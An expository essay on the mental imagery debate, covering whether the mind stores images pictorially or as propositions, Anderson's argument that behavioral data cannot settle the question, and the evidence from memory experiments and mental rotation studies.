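# The Mental Imagery Debate and Whether Behavior Can Reveal the Format of a Representation

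## What the dispute over mental images was about

Most people who try to say how many windows their home has picture each room and count. Psychologists call this experience visual mental imagery, and since the early 1970s they have disputed how the mind represents the information involved. On one view, the mind forms something picture-like, which other mental processes then inspect much as they would inspect a scene. On the rival view, the mind uses a structured description, more like a database entry than a photograph, and the feeling of looking at a picture doesn't reveal how the mind stores the information. Philosophers and psychologists call this the imagery debate. It also raised the broader question of whether anyone can work out the form in which a mind holds its information by observing only what the person does.

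Much of the confusion came from failing to distinguish the experience of imagery, the content of an image and the format in which the mind holds that content. Neither side denied the experience. The psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn, the most persistent critic of mental pictures, accepts in *Seeing and Visualizing* that people have it and largely agree on what it is like, but he disputes the explanation. The vocabulary made it easy to confuse the experience with its explanation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Imagery*, writers use "mental imagery" for the conscious experience, for inner pictures that might cause it, and for whatever inner representations cause it, pictorial or not.

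*Imagery and Imagination*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, uses a comparison to distinguish the experience of a mental image from its cause. Suppose a box shows a crude black-and-white picture of a rabbit on its surface. A slide projector inside may be producing it from another picture. Or a computer may be turning pixels black or grey according to a string of 0s and 1s, in which case nothing inside the box looks like a rabbit. Someone who can see only the surface cannot tell which it is. On this argument, introspection likewise reveals the experience but not whether a picture produces it.

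Content is what an image is about, including how it presents its object. Thinking of a point of light as the morning star therefore differs in content from thinking of it as the planet Venus. Format is the code that carries the content. Pylyshyn complains that people confuse the two, above all when they talk about size. An image of an elephant represents something large, but the image itself need not be large, just as an image of something heavy need not be heavy. He puts a further level below the format, the brain tissue that carries the code.

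### One scene in two formats

In *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery* (1978), the psychologist John Anderson defined a proposition by three properties familiar from logic. A proposition is abstract, meaning that it does not depend on the wording of any particular sentence. It has a truth value, meaning that it can be true or false. It also has rules of formation, which determine what counts as a well-formed proposition. A propositional representation consists of units with these properties.

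In a depictive representation, parts represent parts of the object, and distances between them represent distances on the object. The rear of a depiction of a car represents the rear of the car, whereas the word "my" in the phrase "my car" represents no part of any car. Kosslyn, Pinker and colleagues (1979) credit this example to the philosopher Ned Block.

Take a ball resting on a box. A depictive version could be a grid of cells in which O marks the ball and # marks the box:

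```
. . . . . .
. . O O . .
. . O O . .
. # # # # .
. # # # # .
. # # # # .
```

A propositional version could be a single formula:

```
ON(BALL, BOX)
```

The formula is true if the ball is on the box and false if the ball is on the floor. ON requires two terms, so ON(BALL) is not well formed. The order of the terms also matters, because ON(BOX, BALL) is well formed but means that the box is on the ball. The grid has no part that means "on", so a process that reads the grid has to find the relation, for instance by checking whether the ball's cells lie directly above the box's.

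Anderson regards taking "propositional" to mean "in words" as a basic mistake. An English speaker can report the scene as "the ball is on the box" or "the box has a ball on it", and a German speaker will use different words, but the same formula can represent all of these descriptions. Theorists disagree about how far this should extend, but every propositional system in psychology represents at least some paraphrases in the same way. In *Do We Need Images and Analogues?*, a 1975 conference paper, Pylyshyn regretted having used the word "propositional", because readers kept taking it to refer to sentences, and said he preferred "structured descriptions".

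Anderson admits that his three marks of a propositional representation do not give a test that anyone can simply apply, so he relies on how the term is used. He counts Ross Quillian's networks of linked concepts as propositional, along with the database in SHRDLU, Terry Winograd's program for conversing about toy blocks. He excludes pictures, arrays, procedures and bare associations between ideas.

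The grid above also contains more information than the formula, because it makes the ball half as wide as the box, while the formula doesn't specify the widths. But we can easily add WIDTH(BALL, 2) and WIDTH(BOX, 4), then the positions, and so on until the list holds everything in the grid. Anderson took it as generally conceded that propositions can capture all the information in a picture. If so, even a complete account of what people know about an imagined scene will not show which format they use to represent it.

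### The return of imagery and the attack on it

Introspection was central to early experimental psychology. Francis Galton's questionnaire on visualizing, from around 1880, suggested that researchers could measure acts of imagining (MacKisack, Aldworth and colleagues, 2016, *On Picturing a Candle*). But the evidence still consisted of people's reports about their own minds, and J. B. Watson, who founded behaviorism in 1913, wanted psychology to study only observable behavior. He questioned whether images existed and reduced them to "motor habits in the larynx". Few later behaviorists put it so strongly, but most gave imagery little weight. Imagery became a common topic again only around the end of the 1960s, when cognitive psychology began to displace behaviorism.

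Allan Paivio, Roger Shepard and Stephen Kosslyn brought imagery back into psychology using experiments rather than introspection. They measured how well people remembered words and pictures, or how quickly people answered questions about imagined objects, and argued that the results made sense only if imagery played a part in thinking. Imagery could then be accepted for what it explained, like other things scientists cannot observe directly, such as electrons.

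By then, many psychologists had taken the computer as their model of the mind, and it was easiest to program a computer to store information as descriptions. Kosslyn (1983), in *This Week's Citation Classic*, recalled that many researchers simply assumed the mind did the same. They readily welcomed *What the Mind's Eye Tells the Mind's Brain* (Pylyshyn, 1973), the paper that opened the modern debate. Pylyshyn argued that the experience of imagery reveals nothing about how the mind stores information, and that the mind stores everything, including what underlies imagery, as descriptions.

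Pylyshyn objected to the metaphor of mental images as pictures. People speak of clear and vivid images, of scanning them and of noticing things in them, as if they were looking at pictures. Pylyshyn thought that images behave quite unlike pictures, and Anderson sets out his reasons. One is that images come already interpreted. A person can call up "my living room" by its meaning, without searching through stored snapshots. When people forget part of an image, they lose a meaningful part, such as the light fixture, rather than an arbitrary piece that cuts across several objects, like the torn-off corner of a photograph. Images also lose different information than blurred photographs do. People may recall which objects were in a room but not where they stood, whereas a blurred photograph tends to keep the rough layout and lose the identity of the objects.

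Pylyshyn added an argument from translation. People can describe a remembered scene in words and picture a scene from a description. He argued that to translate between images and words, they need a common code that is neither pictorial nor verbal and that they never experience.

An old worry about who looks at mental images lay behind the dispute. Pylyshyn wrote that if an inner representation is too much like the world, it only moves the problem of perception inside the head, where a small person watching a screen must solve it again.

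Kosslyn and James Pomerantz replied in 1977 with *Imagery, Propositions, and the Form of Internal Representations*, which two journals had rejected. They agreed that the picture-in-the-head theory was untenable but called it a straw man. Anderson quotes them as saying, "No serious student of imagery holds this view." Paivio had made the same complaint a year earlier. Kosslyn later distinguished mental pictures from physical ones, which are of use only to someone with eyes. Computers store pictures as configurations of points in an array and can use the array without anyone looking at it. Kosslyn had already said in 1975, in *On Retrieving Information from Visual Images*, that an image of a triangle need not involve anything triangular in the brain. In that paper, he replaced the small person at the screen with procedures that detect lines, angles and enclosed areas.

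This answers the crudest version of the attack, but if images are not pictures, the theorist has to say what they are, and Anderson thought the imagery camp had not done so. Kosslyn and Pomerantz compared an image to a display on a cathode-ray tube, the screen of an old television. Anderson asked what such a display could be except a picture. Both camps identified an image with the product of perception, but this did not settle what an image is, because they also disagreed about the format of perception.

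Anderson thought the imagery theorists had abandoned the picture theory too soon. To show this, he built a deliberately crude version from grids of colored dots, strings of words, and associations linking the two. In his example of a chess endgame, several small overlapping pictures cover parts of the board, some squares are missing, the black king is in the wrong place, and a verbal label records that the knight attacks the king. The labels explain how a person can retrieve an image by its meaning, and the division into small pictures explains why people forget whole meaningful parts of an image. Two pictures can also be linked as "beside" each other with no record of which is on the left, which gives the right kind of vagueness. The theory contains no propositions, yet it avoids Pylyshyn's objections, which work against a single undivided snapshot.

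Anderson also rejected the argument from translation. If translating pictures into words requires a third code, he argued, then translating pictures into that third code should require a fourth, and so on without end. Pylyshyn replied in *What has language to do with perception?* (1978) that the mind must analyze both sentences and percepts anyway, and that the simplest assumption is that both analyses end in the same code. This is a fair reason to prefer a common code, but it does not establish his 1973 claim that one is necessary.

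In 1975, Stephen Palmer noted in *The Nature of Perceptual Representation* that each side tended to compare a reasonable version of its own format with an unreasonable version of the other's. By 1979, Kosslyn and colleagues conceded that neither Pylyshyn's arguments nor the replies had been definitive, and that most people had kept whichever position they found congenial in the first place.

### Who held what

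Imagery theorists differed more among themselves than their critics suggested. Paivio's dual-code theory gave the mind two linked kinds of representation, one visual and one verbal. Shepard claimed that imagining a change in an object resembles perceiving that change, but he and Peter Podgorny pointed out that this resemblance does not by itself make either representation picture-like. Kosslyn committed himself furthest to picture-like representation. On his theory, an image is a temporary spatial display that the mind generates from more abstract information in long-term memory. He and his colleagues state outright that images cannot be the only form of representation in memory, but his theory did require a depictive stage that plays some part in mental processing. His opponents could accept that people feel as if there were such a display while denying that it explained anything.

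On the other side, Pylyshyn held that people think in an internal symbolic code, "mentalese", which is neither a natural language nor a set of images. He held that the same code also represents what people perceive. He did not rule out other formats, but claimed that none of the evidence required them. Anderson and Gordon Bower had argued in 1973 that people store interpretations of scenes rather than raw visual detail, in the same propositional form that they use for what they hear and read. Geoffrey Hinton joined the opponents of the picture theory in 1979, proposing that images are structural descriptions, which list an object's parts and the relations between them.

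Anderson then abandoned the position he had helped to establish. By 1978 he thought that both sides were trying to use behavioral data to settle a question that such data could not settle.

### A representation predicts nothing by itself

His reason starts from an example that Kosslyn and Pomerantz had used for the opposite purpose. They compared a map with a table of distances between cities. The map is better for seeing quickly whether three cities lie on a straight line, they said, and the table is better for finding the length of a flight from New York to Los Angeles to Miami. They concluded that different formats suit different tasks, so a mind would benefit from having images as well as propositions.

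Anderson replied that both verdicts depend on an assumed procedure. Someone with only the table can test for a straight line by checking whether two of the distances add up to the third, and on some machines that would be faster than scanning a map. Someone who finds addition hard but has a string marked off in miles may do better with the map on the flight problem too. The speed and errors with either format depend on the operations that a person or a machine can carry out on it.

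The theory that people store mental images doesn't predict response times or errors until the theorist specifies how people form, change and read those images. An experiment therefore tests the representation and the processes together. If the prediction fails, the theorist can keep the representation and change the processes.

Pylyshyn agreed that it is meaningless to speak of the structure of a representation apart from the processes that use it. For example, "not (P and Q)" and "not-P or not-Q" look different, but a program that proves theorems can treat them as the same structure. He still defended the view that mental images are descriptions. Anderson went further and offered a proof that behavior cannot show whether a representation is pictorial or propositional. He thought that only "decisive physiological data" could settle the question, though parsimony and efficiency might narrow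 the choice a little. On his argument, an experiment that finds one imagined task takes longer than another tests a format together with a guess about the operations on it. The result is evidence about the format only to the extent that there is independent reason to believe the guess.

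## Memory experiments on words and pictures

The modern case for imagery began with experiments in which people memorized lists of words. In the early 1960s, most psychologists assumed that human memory, beyond simple conditioning, relied on words and silent speech. Paivio suspected that people also used images to remember. His dual coding theory is mainly a claim about how many kinds of representation people use in memory, and memory experiments provide more direct evidence about that number than about the format of each kind.

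### Why two traces should beat one

In dual coding theory, verbal representations and images belong to separate memory systems. The systems work independently but are linked, so the word "cat" can call up an image of a cat, and a picture of a cat can call up the word. When this happens during learning, the person stores two connected traces of one item. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dual Coding and Common Coding Theories of Memory* explains that this should help because an item stored in two places is more likely to survive and be found again.

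Suppose that each trace alone gives a 30 percent chance of recall, and that the two succeed or fail independently. Then the chance that at least one succeeds is

```
1 - (1 - 0.3) × (1 - 0.3) = 0.51
```

Paivio also assumed that how often people form the extra trace depends on the item. They usually name a picture of a familiar object to themselves, less often form an image for a concrete noun such as "apple", and seldom form one for an abstract noun such as "justice". With made-up rates of 90, 60 and 10 percent, expected recall is about 49 percent for pictures, 43 percent for concrete words and 32 percent for abstract words. The theory therefore predicts that people will remember concrete words better than abstract ones (the concreteness effect) and pictures better than words (the picture superiority effect).

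The calculation requires only another trace that can fail separately, whether or not that trace is an image. Anderson and Bower could therefore explain the same results with their single propositional code. On their kind of account, "apple" brings more propositions to mind than "justice" does, and each one gives another way to recall the word. Two propositions that each have a 30 percent chance of leading to recall also give a 51 percent chance overall. Psychologists call this a common-code theory. It is simpler because it needs only one format, though Paivio replied that it then needs more kinds of mental process.

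### Why people remember concrete words better

Concrete words differ from abstract ones in many ways, so researchers had to find out which difference produces the concreteness effect. One early candidate was meaningfulness, roughly the number of associations a word brings to mind. *A comparison of the effectiveness of word Imagery and meaningfulness* (1968) varied meaningfulness separately from imageability, the ease with which a word arouses an image, in lists of noun pairs. People saw one noun of each pair and had to supply the other. Imageable nouns improved recall a great deal, especially as the cue, but more meaningful nouns gave no benefit. This result counted against explaining the concreteness effect by verbal associations alone.

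Paula Schwanenflugel and others proposed a different explanation, context availability, in which imagery plays no part. On this view, people understand and remember a word by relating it to what they already know, and they can more easily think of a situation where "apple" might come up than one for "justice". If this is right, a good context should make abstract material as easy to understand and remember as concrete material, and there is evidence that it can. In *Context and the Recallability of Concrete and Abstract Sentences*, a coherent paragraph improved recall of abstract sentences but made no difference to concrete ones. Dual coding theory doesn't obviously predict this, since a coherent paragraph about abstract matters is still hard to picture.

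The account also predicts that the concreteness effect will disappear when concrete and abstract words are equally easy to place in a context. Schwanenflugel, Akin and Luh (1992), in *Context availability and the recall of abstract and concrete words*, tested this with 28 concrete and 28 abstract nouns. On seven-point scales, the two sets scored almost the same for ease of thinking of a context (5.29 and 5.22) but differed greatly in imageability (6.23 and 2.40). In the first of three experiments, 80 students heard lists of 14 words, spent 15 minutes on a vocabulary test and then tried to recall the words. They still recalled more of the concrete words, which contradicts a strict context account.

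The experimenters tested whether people formed images automatically on hearing a concrete word or only when they thought it would help. They had 96 students either rate each word for imagery, rate it for context, or just memorize the list. In a third experiment, 80 students memorized a list and then ticked the strategies they had used. The table gives the percentage of words recalled, for the matched words only.

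| What people did with the words | Abstract | Concrete |
|---|---|---|
| Memorized them (first experiment) | 20.1 | 32.2 |
| Rated ease of finding a context | 33.9 | 29.9 |
| Rated ease of forming an image | 30.4 | 39.3 |
| Memorized them (second experiment) | 34.8 | 47.3 |
| Memorized them, reported no imagery | 22.1 | 23.8 |
| Memorized them, reported imagery | 13.5 | 23.7 |

The concreteness effect disappeared when people were thinking of contexts, and among those who reported no imagery. Schwanenflugel and colleagues concluded that people use imagery strategically, when they expect it to help. This rules out the simplest version of dual coding, which Paivio did not hold, in which every concrete word evokes an image whether or not the person wants one.

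The last two rows support dual coding less than they seem to. An additional trace should have raised recall of concrete words, but people who reported imagery recalled no more of them than people who didn't. Their concreteness effect came entirely from recalling fewer abstract words, perhaps because they spent their effort on the words they could picture. The difference between the groups' concreteness effects was also not statistically significant, and the students chose their own strategies, so the groups may have differed in other ways. The experiment in which the researchers assigned the task is better evidence.

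Much larger data sets have since made imageability look less important. In *More Is Not Necessarily Better* (2023), Dymarska, Connell and Banks analyzed how well people recognized 5,305 words from lists they had studied. After accounting for ratings of how strongly people experience each word's referent through the senses and through action, they found that imageability still helped, but much less than earlier research had suggested. They also cite their own work on word reading, in which imageability ratings from different groups of people captured very different information, even with identical instructions.

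One of their results is also a problem for common-code theories. Words tied to experience of food and objects were easier to remember, but words tied to experience of the body were harder, because people more often thought they had seen body words that weren't on the list. If richer knowledge only meant more propositions and more routes back to the word, it should have helped in every case. A common-code theorist would have to add that some propositions apply to too many words to help tell those words apart.

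### Why people remember pictures better than words

In the 1968 paper *Why are pictures easier to recall than words?*, Paivio, Rogers and Smythe gave people four attempts at learning either pictures of objects or the objects' names. People recalled more pictures than names, but only on the first two attempts. Lionel Standing used larger sets and showed people each item for five seconds. According to the review *Visual memory*, they remembered 615 of 1,000 words, 770 of 1,000 ordinary photographs and 880 of 1,000 photographs of striking events, such as a dog smoking a pipe.

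If people remember pictures better than words because pictures more often leave two traces, then people who are told to picture each word should remember words as well as pictures. Paivio and Kalman Csapo reported this result in 1973. But the theory doesn't easily explain why people remembered Standing's unusual photographs, such as a dog with a pipe, better than his ordinary ones. People could name an ordinary dog at least as easily as a dog with a pipe, so both should have left two traces.

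The striking photographs may have been harder to confuse with anything else, and the same could be true of pictures in general. Printed words share the same few letters and the same type, whereas drawings of a sheep, a banjo and a peach look very different. *Listening to the Picture-Superiority Effect* (2019) separates this explanation, called physical distinctiveness, from conceptual distinctiveness, the idea that pictures make people think about meaning in a more distinctive way.

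If people remember pictures better because pictures are more physically distinctive, the advantage should shrink when the pictures look more alike or the words look less alike. Dual coding does not predict this. In 1976, Douglas Nelson and his colleagues used similar-looking pictures of objects such as a pencil, a screwdriver and a nail as cues for words. When the pairs were shown at about one a second, people did worse with the pictures than with the printed names. Other experimenters later printed words in a mixture of fonts, sizes and colors. People recognized those words about as well as black-and-white pictures, although they recognized the same pictures much better than words in plain type. The result also held when people recalled the items. An unusual font gives a word no image, so it is hard to see how dual coding could explain these results. Yan, Roberts and Bainbridge (2025) found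 in *Challenging dual-coding theory* that the picture advantage also survives in people who report no voluntary imagery.

Paivio had also argued that people's knowledge of how things look belongs to the image system, which a picture should reach sooner than a word. In *Revisiting the Picture-Superiority Effect in Symbolic Comparisons*, Amrhein, McDaniel and Waddill asked people to compare things on some attribute, using pictures in some trials and words in others. People were not significantly faster with pictures, even in follow-up experiments with more statistical power. The researchers took this as evidence against dual coding and some common-code accounts.

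Picture superiority is thus well established, but it is weak evidence for a second code. Distinctiveness explains the font results better, and that explanation holds whether people store the distinguishing details in an array or as a list of features.

### Instructions to form images

Experimenters can also tell people to use imagery. The usual task is paired-associate learning, in which a person studies pairs such as APPLE–OVEN and later has to recall OVEN when shown APPLE. The experimenter suggests imagining the two things interacting, such as an apple baking in an oven. Thomas, Ayuno and colleagues (2023), in *The relationship between interactive imagery instructions and association-memory*, report that in classic experiments by Bower and David Winzenz, people told to use imagery recalled roughly 20 to 50 percent more than people told to repeat the words. The difference is smaller between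 imagery and making up a sentence that contains both words. Some experiments favored imagery, and another found the two methods about equally good.

When people memorize word pairs, the interaction between the imagined things matters more than the imagery itself. Nelson, Greene and colleagues compared people who imagined the two things in each pair separately with people who imagined them interacting. The group with separate images recalled an average of 13.6 words, while the groups with interacting images averaged between 21.8 and 23.6. Forming several interacting images for a pair was no better than forming one. If the benefit came just from adding an image trace to each word, separate images should have worked nearly as well, and extra images should have helped further. A person who imagines an apple in an oven has recorded a relation between them, which a propositional theory can express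 directly as IN(APPLE, OVEN).

Thomas and colleagues looked for signs that the image itself was responsible for the gain from imagery instructions. In their first experiment, 227 students studied eight lists of eight pairs, and half of the students received imagery instructions after the fourth list. The students also rated the vividness of their imagery in a questionnaire and took a paper-folding test, in which they worked out where the holes would be after a folded sheet was punched and opened. Neither score explained how much a student gained from the instructions. In a later experiment, people who reported little or no imagery gained as much as everyone else.

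The researchers also tested whether people remembered which word had been on the left. They told some people to always imagine the left-hand thing on top of the other, so that CAT–DOG became a cat on top of a dog, but this did not improve memory for the order. Either a picture of a cat on a dog or the proposition ON(CAT, DOG) could have preserved the order, so the failure must lie in what people encoded or in how they used it later.

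### Imageable words and vivid imaginers

Paivio concluded in 1971 that imageability predicted memory better than any other property of words that psychologists had studied. Richardson (1979) pointed out in *Correlations between imagery and memory across stimuli and across subjects* that carefully run studies had found no link between how vivid people's imagery was and how much they remembered, although Paivio's conclusion would lead one to expect people with vivid imagery to remember more.

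The two kinds of study may have measured imagery differently, so Richardson took both measures from the same ratings. Twenty-seven students rated 40 nouns for how easily each aroused an image and then took an unexpected recall test. With the first and last five nouns excluded, the correlation between a noun's average rating and how many students recalled it was +0.28, just short of statistical significance. The correlation between a student's average rating and how many nouns the student recalled was −0.07. An experiment this small can't show by itself that the two correlations differ, but a second experiment also fitted the earlier pattern.

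Richardson favored the explanation that one person's ratings can't be calibrated against another's. One student's 6 may describe the same experience as another's 4. This matters little when comparing words, because the same students rate all of them, but it can make a comparison between students meaningless. The argument is a good one for questionnaires, but it doesn't explain why tests of spatial ability, which have right answers, had also failed to predict memory. Exceptions include a 2019 study, cited by Thomas and colleagues, in which spatial scores predicted recall among people who had learned the traditional memory technique of placing items along an imagined route.

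People who report clearer mental pictures don't remember more, and Pylyshyn's supporters could take this as a sign that the experience of imagery plays no role in memory. That would not settle the format of the representation, since a person might use a depictive representation and have only a faint experience of it, or none. But a theorist who explains the concreteness effect by the pictures people see in their minds has to explain why clearer pictures don't go with better memory.

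### The number of codes and their format

Both sides of the imagery debate drew on memory results, partly because most people who believed in two codes also believed in picture-like images. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the two beliefs as separate and notes that theorists have combined them differently. George Baylor in 1972 and David Kieras in 1978 proposed versions of dual coding in which the images are propositional. Philosophers such as Berkeley and Hume thought all ideas were picture-like, which amounts to a common code made of images.

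The best memory evidence for more than one code is that Schwanenflugel and colleagues could make the concreteness effect appear or disappear by changing what people did with the same words. This evidence is modest, because a common-code theorist can say that rating a word for imagery leads people to store additional propositions about how the thing looks. Anderson thought that parsimony and efficiency might decide between one code and two. The format would still be open, because a dual-code theorist could replace every stored picture with a list of parts and relations, keep the assumption that it can be retrieved independently of the word, and predict the same recall.

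## Response times for rotated figures

Memory experiments count what people recall but reveal little about how they recall it. Roger Shepard and his students at Stanford instead timed people while they compared objects in different orientations. The further apart the orientations, the longer people took, as if they were turning one object in their heads at a steady speed. Many psychologists considered this the best evidence that people think with images.

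### Turning blocks

Shepard and Metzler (1971), in *Mental Rotation of Three-Dimensional Objects*, showed eight adults 1,600 pairs of line drawings each. Every drawing depicted an arm-like object made of ten cubes, with three right-angled bends. In half the pairs, the two objects had the same shape, usually in different orientations. In the other half, one object was a rotated mirror image of the other. People pulled one lever for "same" and another for "different", as fast as they could without making mistakes. Because mirror images have matching parts, people could not tell the objects apart by looking for a distinctive feature.

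The drawings in each "same" pair differed in orientation by 0° to 180°, in steps of 20°. In half of these pairs, one drawing was a copy of the other, rotated on the page. In the rest, the object itself had turned about a vertical axis, so the two drawings showed it from different sides.

People got only 3.2 percent of the pairs wrong. When the shapes were the same, response time rose in a straight line with the angle between them, from about 1 second at 0° to between 4 and 6 seconds at 180°, depending on the person:

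```
time = a + b × angle
```

The intercept, a, is the time for steps that take equally long at every angle, such as taking in the drawings and pulling the lever. The slope, b, is the extra time for each degree. Shepard and Metzler estimated that people turned the objects at roughly 60° per second, so b is about 1/60 of a second. If a is 1 second, a pair that differs by 90° should take 1 + 90/60 = 2.5 seconds. Someone who needed 6 seconds at 180° spent 5 of them turning the object, at only 36° per second. But the line was straight for all eight people, with no statistically significant curve in anyone's results.

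All the participants said afterwards that they had imagined one object turning until it lined up with the other, and that they could not do this above a certain speed. They do seem to have spent most of their response time on the turning itself, since knowing the axis and direction in advance, as they did in some blocks of trials, cut their times by no more than 20 percent.

The slope and intercept were nearly the same for objects turned in depth as for drawings turned on the page. This would be surprising if people compared the drawings as flat patterns, because turning a drawing on the page leaves its lines and angles unchanged, whereas turning the object in depth stretches some lines, shortens others and brings new faces into view. People must therefore have used information about the solid object. A flat grid like the earlier one of the ball on the box would not be enough, because it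 contains nothing about the far side of either object. Niall (1997), in *'Mental rotation', pictured rotation, and tandem rotation in depth*, disputes this equivalence and argues that the effect in depth differs in kind from the effect on the page and that the angle in depth doesn't always predict response time.

### Tilted letters

People shown two drawings might have looked back and forth between them, for example, instead of turning an image. Cooper and Shepard (1973), in *The time required to prepare for a rotated stimulus*, showed eight people one letter or digit at a time, tilted by some multiple of 60°, and asked whether it was normal or backward. Average response times rose from about 500 milliseconds for upright characters to about 1,000 for upside-down ones. They rose equally for clockwise and counterclockwise tilts, which suggests that people turned each character the shorter way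 to upright.

People can choose the shorter direction of rotation only if they already know which character they are looking at and how far it is tilted, and apparently they do. Koriat, Norman and Kimchi (1991) cite experiments in which people identified tilted letters about equally fast at any angle. People can recognize an upside-down R without mentally rotating it, and seem to need rotation only to tell it from its mirror image.

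Response times for letters did not increase in a straight line with tilt. The first 60° added much less time than the last 60°. Cooper and Shepard attributed this to familiar characters having a natural upright position, unlike the block figures. Hock and Tromley (1978), in *Mental rotation and perceptual uprightness*, turned this explanation into a prediction. They supposed that people store a letter with its highest point marked "top" and its lowest marked "bottom", and that a tilted letter still counts as upright while those marks fit. By this rule, a long, narrow L still counts as upright at 72°, but a circular G already does not at 36°. Nine students then judged letters of different shapes. Their times for L and J stayed fairly flat at small tilts before climbing, while their times for G and e showed no significant curve. Beyond 108°, where none of the letters counts as upright, all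 the lines were straight.

This makes the letter results consistent with the block results, but it labels parts of the letter to do so, as a structural description would.

Cooper and Shepard also tested whether people could mentally rotate a character before it appeared. They showed an outline of the upright character for two seconds and then an arrow pointing to where its top would be. When the arrow stayed up for a full second, people answered in about 400 milliseconds whatever the tilt. When it lasted only a tenth of a second, their times rose with tilt as steeply as they did with no warning, and at durations in between they rose less steeply. In another condition, people saw the outline already tilted to the right angle. They answered only about 20 milliseconds faster than when they had the arrow for a full second, so an image they had rotated themselves was almost as useful as a rotated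 drawing.

### Testing people partway through a rotation

A straight-line relationship between response time and angle is only indirect evidence that people imagine the figure passing through the orientations in between. It shows that going from orientation A to C takes as long as going from A to B and then from B to C, but it doesn't show that people imagine the figure at B along the way. Cooper (1976), in *Demonstration of a mental analog of an external rotation*, tried to test people while they were imagining the figure at B.

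Cooper's six subjects had taken part in earlier experiments, so she already knew how fast each of them turned each shape in their minds. On every trial, the subject saw an irregular polygon for two seconds, then looked at a blank circle and imagined the polygon turning clockwise. At some point a test shape appeared, and the subject had to say whether it was the polygon or its mirror image. Cooper used each subject's speed to work out what orientation the imagined shape should have reached by then. For example, someone who turned a shape at 1.5° per millisecond should reach 120° after 80 milliseconds.

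When the test shape appeared in the expected orientation, people answered equally fast wherever that was. Their average times for the 12 orientations differed by no more than 32 milliseconds. When it appeared in some other orientation, the time rose in a straight line with the size of the mismatch:

```
time in milliseconds = 535 + 1.59 × degrees from the expected orientation
```

A test shape 120° away from where it should have been therefore took about 726 milliseconds.

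Six of the 12 expected orientations lay halfway between the ones people had seen in the earlier experiments. People were no slower at the halfway points, though they should have been if they had been jumping from one familiar orientation to the next. Unexpected orientations did slow them down, so they could not have been relying on some feature that identifies the polygon at any angle.

Cooper's experiment is the strongest behavioral evidence that people pass through intermediate orientations. She estimated how fast people rotated a shape in one task and used that speed to predict which orientation they would be ready for at a given moment in another. The main weakness is that she told people to imagine the shape turning, so they may have tried to produce the results they thought she wanted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Rotation* raises this worry but points out that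 it hardly applies to experiments like the one with blocks, where nobody told people to use imagery.

Cooper could not tell whether the turning was continuous or went in steps of up to 30°. She also wrote that the inner process only has to pass through a series of states, in each of which the person is most ready for the object in one particular orientation. The process need not share the object's structure. Shepard called any process with this kind of correspondence "analog". Either a picture that has turned 90° or a description whose entry for orientation is currently 90° could put a person in such a state.

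### Whole figures or parts

Even Shepard and Metzler's subjects described something less tidy than a rigid object turning all at once, which is what the idea of rotation suggests. For mirror-image pairs, they said they lined up one end of an object with the corresponding end of the other and then found that the far ends did not match.

Eye movements fit that description. Marcel Just and Patricia Carpenter tracked people's gaze during the block task and summarized the results in *The role of eye-fixation research in cognitive psychology* (1976). People first searched for two segments that looked as if they might correspond, then looked back and forth between them. Every additional 50° between the objects added one switch of gaze and 800 milliseconds. Finally, people checked whether the same rotation would line up the rest. Just and Carpenter concluded that people were turning one segment at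 a time, in steps of about 50°, and comparing after each step. That works out to about 62° per second, almost exactly Shepard and Metzler's estimate, so rotation in separate steps can produce the same average speed as smooth rotation.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Just and Carpenter treated the extra eye movements as an alternative explanation to mental rotation. Their own summary is milder and still includes people rotating segments. Eye movements alone also couldn't explain the results for the letters and polygons, because there was no second figure to look at.

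The linear rise in response time with angle may depend on practice. Shepard and Metzler's subjects each spent eight to ten hours on the task. *Cognitive Strategies in the Mental Rotation Task Revealed by Eye Tracking*, a conference abstract on a large sample of undergraduates, reports that response times and gaze switches rose as the angle went from 20° to 60° but leveled off between 120° and 160°. It suggests that people may change strategy when the angle is large.

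People also do less mental rotation when a figure has landmarks, which are unique features that are visible from a distance and show which way the figure is facing. Hochberg and Gellman (1977), in *The effect of landmark features on mental rotation times*, varied how noticeable the landmarks were and found that both the slope and the intercept changed. Pylyshyn later described the result more strongly, saying that the rotation effect disappears when such landmarks are available. On its own, this is weak evidence against rotating whole images, because people who can rotate an image might not do so when a single feature is enough to give the answer.

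Pylyshyn's own experiments are a more direct test. In *The rate of "mental rotation" of images* (1979), he reasoned that if people turn a whole figure and only then compare it with another, a harder comparison should add the same amount of time at every angle, raising the intercept a but not the slope b. So he asked people to decide whether a small figure was part of a larger one shown at a different angle, rather than whether two figures were mirror images.

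In his first experiment, with 13 people, the speed of rotation varied from figure to figure. But the triangular figures he had expected to be easiest were the slowest, and several people admitted that they had not always rotated the figure as instructed. For the second experiment he borrowed figures from Stephen Palmer, who had already measured how naturally different groups of lines stand out as parts. Each large figure had six lines and each small one had three. People rotated the large figure at about 121° per second when the three lines formed a natural part of it, and at about 54° per second when they did not. At those speeds, a 105° rotation takes about 0.9 seconds in the first case and 1.9 seconds in the second, and the difference grows with the angle.

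If people had turned the whole figure before comparing any part of it, poor parts should not have lengthened the time per degree. Pylyshyn concluded that people analyze the figure into parts, then turn and compare it piece by piece. He allowed that turning each piece might still be an analog process. The difference between good and poor parts was large, but the second experiment had only four subjects, all of whom had been in the first. A defender of whole images could also keep that representation and revise the process, answering that a poor part makes people lose their place and turn the image again, which would lengthen the time per degree in the same way.

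The evidence on complexity is weaker. In 1976, Lynn Cooper and Peter Podgorny found that people mentally rotated polygons with 24 corners as fast as polygons with six. Pylyshyn pointed out that Cooper and Podgorny had chosen wrong answers that resembled the right one equally closely for every polygon, which would have made the comparisons equally hard. On his account, the speeds should then be equal too, so the result is compatible with both views.

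### Why a straight line does not require a picture

In 1974 the psychologist Fred Attneave wrote, in a passage that Pylyshyn quotes, that he had "no idea how anybody could possibly account for these results" without an analog medium. But storing a figure as a picture does not explain why turning it takes time. A graphics program can turn a picture in one go. To turn a point (x, y) through an angle θ about the center, it calculates the new position as

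```
x' = x cos θ − y sin θ
y' = x sin θ + y cos θ
```

Calculating a figure's rotated coordinates takes as long for 10° as for 170°, so a program that did this in one step would take the same time for every angle. To explain why response times rise with the angle, a theorist has to assume that the mind can turn the figure only a little at a time. If each step covers 10° and takes a sixth of a second, a half-turn takes 18 steps and 3 seconds, as in Shepard and Metzler's experiment. The predicted times are the same if the mind holds the figure as a list of propositions such as AT(CORNER, 3, 2) and updates the numbers in 10° steps. Anderson worked out a propositional model of letter rotation in 1978.

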